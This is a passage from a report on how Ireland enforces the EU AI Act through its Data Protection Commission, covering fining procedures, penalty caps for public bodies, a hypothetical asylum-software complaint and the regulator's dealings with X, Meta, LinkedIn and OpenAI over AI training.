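4. The adjudicator allows at least 30 working days for written submissions, can demand evidence and may hold a hearing if the facts are still in dispute. The test is the balance of probabilities. An adjudicator who finds an infringement also sets the fine.
5. The authority has 14 working days to adopt the finding, or to decline it if it is not satisfied that there was a breach. If the adjudicator found no infringement, the authority has to accept that.
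6. The company or public body has 28 working days to appeal to the High Court. If it does not appeal, the authority has to ask the same court to confirm the decision, and the fine takes effect only then.

The High Court's role probably reflects the Irish constitution, which largely reserves the administration of justice to judges. An uncontested case should be quick, because the court has to accept the adjudicator's findings of fact and can refuse confirmation only for a fundamental and obvious error of law or a manifestly excessive fine. On appeal, it can also annul a decision for a serious error of fact or an unfair procedure.

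An adjudicator decides the case rather than the people who investigated it, which is fairer to the accused and may help fines withstand a court challenge. It also makes fining slow and could make it expensive for the authority, which pays the adjudicator a fixed amount for every working day from assignment to finding and bears its own costs. Any fine goes to the Exchequer. A small authority could well decide that a contravention notice is enough.

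Adjudicators are less separate from the government. The AI Office nominates them, the minister appoints them, and the government can remove them, but only on grounds such as serious misconduct or a conflict of interest.

Two authorities do not use this procedure. The Central Bank keeps its own, and the members of the Competition and Consumer Protection Commission decide on fines themselves. Ireland therefore has three ways of imposing fines under the AI Act, and the Office's coordinating role does not include merging them.

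### The ceilings, and the cap for public bodies

The AI Act sets the maximum fines for companies. Section 105 of the 2026 Act adds a much lower cap for Irish public bodies.

| Infringement | Maximum for a company | Maximum for a public body |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of an Article 5 ban | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover | €1 million |
| Breach of the main duties of providers, deployers and others, including transparency duties | €15 million or 3% | €1 million |
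| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information given to an authority | €7.5 million or 1% | €1 million |

For most companies the higher of the two figures applies, and for small and medium-sized ones the lower.

The cap matters a great deal to the DPC, though hardly at all to a regulator of toys or lifts, because most users in the Article 74(8) areas are public bodies. A €1 million fine is small next to a police force's budget. The state would also largely be paying itself, since the fine goes to the Exchequer, which funds the force.

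The €1 million cap on fines for public bodies does not protect their private suppliers. If a company sells the Garda Síochána a defective system, the company faces fines up to the full ceiling for its own breaches, while the force faces at most €1 million for misusing the system. If a public body develops its own software, the cap also applies to it as a provider. A notice that takes a system out of service is probably a stronger sanction against the state than any fine the Act allows. Publicity may also matter more than the fine, and the DPC could publish an adjudicator's finding after adopting it.

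### The two paragraphs left out

All of this assumes that the DPC can use the fining procedure. Section 78 lists the eleven authorities that may do so. According to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, S.I. No. 403 of 2026 brought the Act into operation on 31 July except for two entries on that list. The exceptions are paragraph (a), which names Coimisiún na Meán, and paragraph (e), which names the DPC.

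The notice gives no reason for excluding the two regulators. The DPC has been a market surveillance authority since July 2025, so late designation is not a convincing explanation. The Health Service Executive and the Workplace Relations Commission were very likely not designated until S.I. 405, yet their entries came into force with the rest. Both excluded regulators already have their own procedures for fines in other fields and strong guarantees of independence under EU law. The government may have wanted more time to work out how adjudicators appointed by a minister would fit with these, but this is a guess.

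Until a further ministerial order commences paragraph (e), the DPC can carry out inspections and serve both kinds of notice, but it has no way to secure a fine under the AI Act. Its inspectors can even serve a notice of suspected non-compliance, because section 79 allows officers of any authority using these powers to do so. However, they cannot refer the case further, because a referral needs the consent of an authority on the list.

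The DPC can still bring a District Court case against anyone who ignores a notice without a reasonable excuse, and the maximum penalty is a class A fine (€5,000) or six months in prison. Obstructing an inspector carries a heavier maximum penalty of a €250,000 fine or five years in prison on indictment. But knowingly giving an inspector misleading information is not an offence under section 70. The Act deals with it through administrative fines, so the DPC may have no direct sanction for it.

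For now, the gap matters most to Coimisiún na Meán, because the bans and the transparency duties already apply. If the regulator upheld ICCL's complaint about TikTok, it could order changes to the recommender system, but it could not start the procedure for a fine of up to 7% of turnover. The AI Act requires member states to provide effective penalties, and Ireland would struggle to show that €5,000 is effective against a company of TikTok's size.

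### A complaint about an asylum system

Suppose that in 2028 the immigration authorities start using software, bought from a private company, that rates how credible an asylum applicant's account is. They refuse a woman's claim, and her solicitor discovers that the software gave her a low score because it misread her dialect.

She complains to the AI Office, which passes the complaint to the DPC and tells her so. The DPC asks the company for its documentation and training data, which the company would commit an offence by withholding. Inspectors then visit the immigration offices. They find that the training data contained almost no speakers of her dialect, and that officials accepted the scores without checking them. The gap in the training data suggests a breach by the company as provider, and the officials' failure to check the scores suggests one by the authorities as deployer.

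The DPC serves contravention notices on the company and the authorities. The company must correct the software, and the authorities must have trained staff review every score. If inspectors think more applicants are at risk in the meantime, they can serve a prohibition notice and have the software taken out of use at once. These steps are the same whether or not a fine is possible.

If it is, the DPC can also refer both cases for adjudication. The company could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its turnover, and the authorities up to €1 million, for what they did before the notices arrived. With submissions, a hearing and an appeal, a final decision might not come until 2029 or later.

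If the route is closed, a company that sold defective software for months and then obeyed the notice would pay no fine under the AI Act. If it ignored the notice, it would risk prosecution and a fine of at most €5,000. The DPC could still fine the immigration authorities if they had also breached the GDPR, but it could not fine a supplier that never handled the applicants' data.

Either way, the DPC cannot grant the woman asylum or reopen her claim. She has to appeal the refusal separately, and the DPC's evidence could help her. But if the case has gone to adjudication, section 97 may prevent her from relying on much of that evidence in court until the High Court confirms the decision.

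## What the data protection commissioners have said and done about AI

Three commissioners run the DPC and would decide how hard to press a case like this one. Des Hogan, the chairperson, took office in February 2024 after nine years as an assistant chief state solicitor. He was previously acting chief executive of the Irish Human Rights Commission, according to the Law Library's *Dr. Des Hogan* (2024). Dale Sunderland, a deputy commissioner at the DPC, became a commissioner the same month. They replaced Helen Dixon, who had been the sole commissioner. Niamh Sweeney began a five-year term as the third commissioner on 13 October 2025, according to Bracy's *New Irish Data Protection Commissioner Niamh Sweeney addresses scrutiny over her appointment* (2026).

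The Data Protection Act 2018 gives the chairperson a casting vote if the commissioners are tied. Ties are rare with three commissioners, but Sweeney used to work for Meta and stands aside from some decisions about it. Hogan and Sunderland then decide without her, and Hogan's casting vote as chairperson would settle a disagreement between them.

### Statements on the AI Act and on resources

The commissioners often speak about AI but have said little about the Article 74(8) areas. Sunderland came closest to addressing them at a William Fry summit in Dublin on 14 May 2026. He said that the market surveillance role "breaks new ground for the DPC" but that regulating AI is not new to it, because it already oversees large language models under the GDPR. He added that this GDPR work remains the DPC's "top priority", according to the Law Society Gazette's *Box-tickers will find AI Office regime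 ‘challenging’* (2026). The DPC is therefore likely to delay its AI Act work if it is short of staff.

Both men have asked for more resources. Hogan told the Oireachtas committee on AI on 24 February 2026 that regulators need "sustained support from Government" as their duties grow, according to the Law Society Gazette's *CnaM calls for stronger laws on AI images* (2026). In May Sunderland asked for staff and technical expertise. The DPC had funding of €29.12 million in 2025, about €1 million more than in 2024, and 295 staff at the end of the year, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). One deputy commissioner, Gráinne Hawkes, handles the AI Act as well as European and international affairs. Sweeney told a conference in Washington in 2026 that staff growth "has plateaued". None of the three appears to have said publicly how many people the new role needs.

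The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before risky processing, and the AI Act will require public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it. In May, Sunderland suggested building one process that serves both. This would save the Garda Síochána some duplication, but the fundamental rights assessment is broader, because a system could handle personal data lawfully and still treat one ethnic group worse than another.

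Hogan has said more about innovation. In his foreword to the annual report, he wrote that the DPC had tried to uphold the view that "innovation and regulation can and must co-exist". He told the AI committee in February that the pace of AI had "taken everyone by surprise", according to The Irish Times' *Changes to make online world safer have ‘not been sufficient’* (2026). He also argued that people will see AI's benefits only if someone addresses its risks.

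The DPC's views on police biometrics have mostly come from its officials. Before he became a commissioner, Sunderland told the Oireachtas justice committee that an earlier bill on Garda recording devices gave "no legal basis" for this kind of processing. The Law Society Gazette's *Doubts expressed on garda use of facial recognition tech* reports that ICCL cited his evidence. David Murphy and Andrew Carroll represented the DPC when the same committee examined the outline of the facial recognition legislation on 13 February 2024, according to the official record of the Houses of the Oireachtas. In its written submission, the DPC accepted that the technology could help gardaí but warned of "serious risks" and asked for safeguards to be written into the legislation, The Irish Times (2024) reported. Since taking office, neither Hogan nor Sunderland appears to have addressed police biometrics,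 asylum tools, court software or election chatbots at length.

The DPC has published little about these areas either. The chapter on its functions in its 2025 annual report covers data protection law but omits the AI Act. Its web page *What is the DPC's role to regulate Artificial Intelligence?* attributes its AI Act powers partly to "forthcoming legislation" that will update the 2026 Act "to provide for supervision and enforcement powers". This legislation seems to involve more than an order enabling fines. The wording of the 2026 Act already allows the DPC's inspectors to serve notices, so the DPC may read its present powers more narrowly or expect a procedure of its own.

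### The 2026 study of AI supervision

On 25 September 2026, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) published *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, a study of how one of its units supervised AI from 2021 to 2025. The unit deals with multinational technology companies and did all of this work under the GDPR. Typically, a company tells the DPC about a product before launch and shares its risk assessment, and the DPC asks questions and recommends changes. The DPC calls this process a "quasi-regulatory sandbox". It is voluntary and separate from the sandboxes in the AI Act.

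The companies included Apple, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X, according to the Data Protection Commission (2026). Their products ranged from large language models to facial recognition and age checks. The DPC reports a significant increase in AI work over the five years, partly because of generative AI.

Hogan gave the AI committee some figures in February. Deputy commissioner Cathal Ryan gave others at a conference in May, which Linkomies covered in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*. The figure for transparency comes from *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026).

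| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| AI products and services that the DPC discussed with companies, 2021–2025 | About 180 |
| AI's share of the DPC's engagement with controllers | 25% |
| Generative AI's share of that AI work | 79% |
| AI engagements in 2024 and 2025 that led to formal recommendations | 59% |
| Supervision decisions that involved transparency | 72% |

The last row probably refers to recommendations, because formal decisions come from the DPC's inquiries and not from this unit.

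One of the DPC's main concerns was transparency, which requires a company to tell people clearly what it will do with their data. Some companies had reasons for withholding details. For example, a fraudster who learns how a detection system works might evade it. The DPC answered that explaining the processing afterwards does not replace the duty to explain it beforehand. The other main concern was companies' use of "legitimate interests" to train AI. This legal basis lets a company process personal data without consent if it needs the data for a legitimate purpose and people's rights do not outweigh that purpose. The DPC expects more cases about AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user.

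Two examples from the annual report show how much the results vary. OpenAI told the DPC in February 2025 that it planned to launch ChatGPT Agent, which can compare flight prices or book a restaurant. The DPC asked to see how the system worked behind the interface, but the changes it obtained were to notices and help pages. LinkedIn made larger changes to its plan to train its models on members' data. After the DPC objected, the company used less data from a shorter period, strengthened the protection of under-18s and filtered out sensitive material such as trade union content.

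Sunderland said in May that companies had mostly accepted the DPC's recommendations. However, the study is the DPC's account of its own work, and the number of recommendations is a weak measure of how much better protected users are. The DPC also stresses that it has not approved LinkedIn's AI training or found it compliant.

### AI agents and private messages

The DPC used the same method in its most recent intervention. On 4 December 2026, it announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* that several companies had dropped plans to train AI on private messages, which they had intended to extract when users connected an agent to their email or messaging accounts.

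An agent with access to an inbox can also read what other people have written to its owner. Those people probably do not know about the agent and have had no chance to object. The DPC told the companies that training on private communications does not comply with the GDPR. The DPC normally asks for better notices, so such a categorical statement is unusual.

The DPC was less absolute about special category data, such as health information. Companies may use it for training only if they comply fully with the GDPR, and several have committed not to use it. Talks with the companies continue. The DPC did not name the companies, so users cannot tell whether their email provider made this commitment.

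### X, Meta and the European opinion

Not every company has accepted the DPC's advice. In August 2024, the DPC asked the High Court to stop X from training its chatbot Grok on European users' public posts. It applied under the Data Protection Act 2018, which allows urgent applications to protect people's rights. The GRC Report's *Irish DPC Report Shows Continued AI Scrutiny, Record Fines, & Public Concern* notes that X suspended the processing. The case ended that September, when X made its undertaking to do so permanent.

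The undertaking covered only posts that X collected between May and August 2024. In April 2025, the DPC opened an inquiry into X's wider use of European posts to train Grok. In February 2026, it announced a second inquiry, into sexualised images of real people, including children, that users allegedly made with Grok. The AI Act's ban on systems that generate such images came later, so the DPC has to judge this conduct under the GDPR. It does not appear to have announced a decision in either inquiry.

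The dispute with X raised questions that every European data protection authority faced. In September 2024, the DPC asked the EDPB to answer them for the whole EU, and the EDPB issued Opinion 28/2024 that December. It concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, that companies may rely on legitimate interests for training if they pass the usual test, and that unlawful training can make later use of the model unlawful too. National authorities still have to apply the opinion case by case.

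Meta planned to train its language model on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram, but paused the plan in June 2024. The GRC Report says an enforcement measure required the pause, while the Data Protection Commission (DPC) says Meta agreed to a request. Meta returned with new documents in February 2025. At the DPC's urging, it gave users clearer notices, more warning and a simpler objection form, and added measures to remove identifying details from the data.

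Meta then went ahead with the training in 2025. It has to report to the DPC on its safeguards after training on European data. The DPC has not declared the training lawful. The DPC obtained a better opt-out, but Meta did not have to ask for consent, so it could still train on the public posts of users who missed the notices.

### Is the DPC too slow, or too close to the companies?

In March 2026, the DPC still had 111 complaints open from May 2018 to 2020, 102 from 2021, 155 from 2022 and 248 from 2023, according to The Irish Times (2026). Its fines also take years to collect. *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the DPC had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, of which companies had paid barely €20 million.

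The commissioners mostly blame litigation for uncollected fines. An Irish court has to confirm a fine before the DPC can collect it, as with fines under the 2026 Act. Hogan told the AI committee that large platforms were contesting all but two of their fines, often through an appeal and a judicial review at once. According to the Irish Examiner's *Commission facing Big Tech's 'very well-resourced legal teams' in data protection cases*, he asked whether the state wanted to have legal teams as strong as the platforms'. He also said that inquiries take years because the DPC is careful to treat the parties fairly. Sweeney argued in Washington that orders to change a product often do more good than fines. Instagram and TikTok, for example, had to make under-18s' accounts private by default.

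Litigation explains the unpaid fines well, but it is a weaker explanation for a complaint that has been open since 2018. Rising demand is part of the problem, and Hogan blames some of it on people who use AI to write long complaints. *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (Brennan, 2026) reports that the commissioners advised people at the launch of the annual report to "submit something short and to the point". Hogan's foreword refers to a 45% increase in complaints in 2025, but that figure includes requests for advice. Complaints alone rose by nearly a quarter, to 3,681.

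At the February hearing, the opposition TD (member of the Dáil) Paul Murphy asked whether the DPC was "too close to big tech". Hogan pointed to the DPC's billions in fines and promised that it regulates without fear or favour, according to The Journal's *Ireland's DPC has pushed back against a TD's allegation*.

Max Schrems, co-founder of the privacy group NOYB, called it "mind-blowing" that Sweeney, a former Meta lobbyist, had joined the DPC. A group of European privacy experts and campaigners also wrote to the DPC about their misgivings. Hogan rejected the criticism, saying that candidates go through an independent selection process, as he had. Sweeney accepted that scrutiny was appropriate. She said the commissioners had agreed on her first day that she would take no part in certain decisions about Meta or Stripe, a payments company where she had also worked.

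The scope of this arrangement is not entirely clear. Bracy reports that it covers matters that arose while the commissioner worked at each company, which for Meta means 2015 to 2021. Meta's plans for AI training came later, so if she stands aside only from matters that arose during her time there, she could take part in decisions about the training.

The DPC's method is open to a similar objection whoever the commissioners are. In its award application, *Global Awards Entry Form 2025* (2025), the DPC described an "engagement driven strategy on AI since 2023". The DPC advises companies in private and may later have to investigate products it helped to shape. Its court action against X shows that it will confront a company when advice fails, but outsiders see little of the advice.

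### From technology companies to the state

The DPC has much more experience with technology companies than with the police. Of its 1,222 supervision engagements in 2025, 498 concerned multinational technology companies, according to the law firm Arthur Cox, and 80 came from law enforcement, according to William Fry.

Some of the DPC's experience should carry over. Its staff have read thousands of pages of technical and legal documents about AI, and they know what a poor risk assessment looks like. They have also examined Meta's use of facial recognition to find advertisements in which fraudsters misuse celebrities' faces, and the DPC pressed the company to explain the processing better. Those celebrities had opted in, and Meta scans only advertisements it already suspects. A Garda search of CCTV footage differs because the people filmed have not opted in and a false match could lead to an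 arrest.

The usual remedies are also poorly suited to the state's use of AI. A clearer notice or an easier opt-out helps a Facebook user, but a suspect or an asylum applicant generally cannot opt out. Under the high-risk duties, the DPC will instead have to judge a system's accuracy, training data and human oversight. Sunderland's request for technical expertise matters most here, because reading documents may not be enough to discover that a system fails on one dialect or skin colour.

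The DPC also has less leverage over public bodies than over technology companies. A technology company has good reason to take advice early because it wants a smooth European launch and risks a fine based on its worldwide turnover. The maximum fine for a public body is much lower. However, the DPC often sees the state's plans while they are still draft laws. It commented on 77 legislative proposals in 2025, though the government does not have to follow its comments.

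The DPC has taken action against public bodies. In 2021 it fined Limerick City and County Council €110,000 over CCTV and other surveillance. Its most relevant decision concerns the Public Services Card, which people need for many welfare services. The Department of Social Protection used facial matching to check whether an applicant had already registered under another name. In May 2025, after an inquiry of almost four years, the DPC found that the department had no valid legal basis for collecting the biometric data. The DPC fined the department €550,000 and ordered it to stop collecting the data within nine months unless it could identify a valid legal basis.

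Hogan told the AI committee that public bodies had accepted every other fine. The department challenged this one in the High Court, where a hearing was due in March 2026. The case tests whether the DPC can make a government department stop using biometrics, and police or immigration authorities could raise similar arguments against an order under the AI Act.
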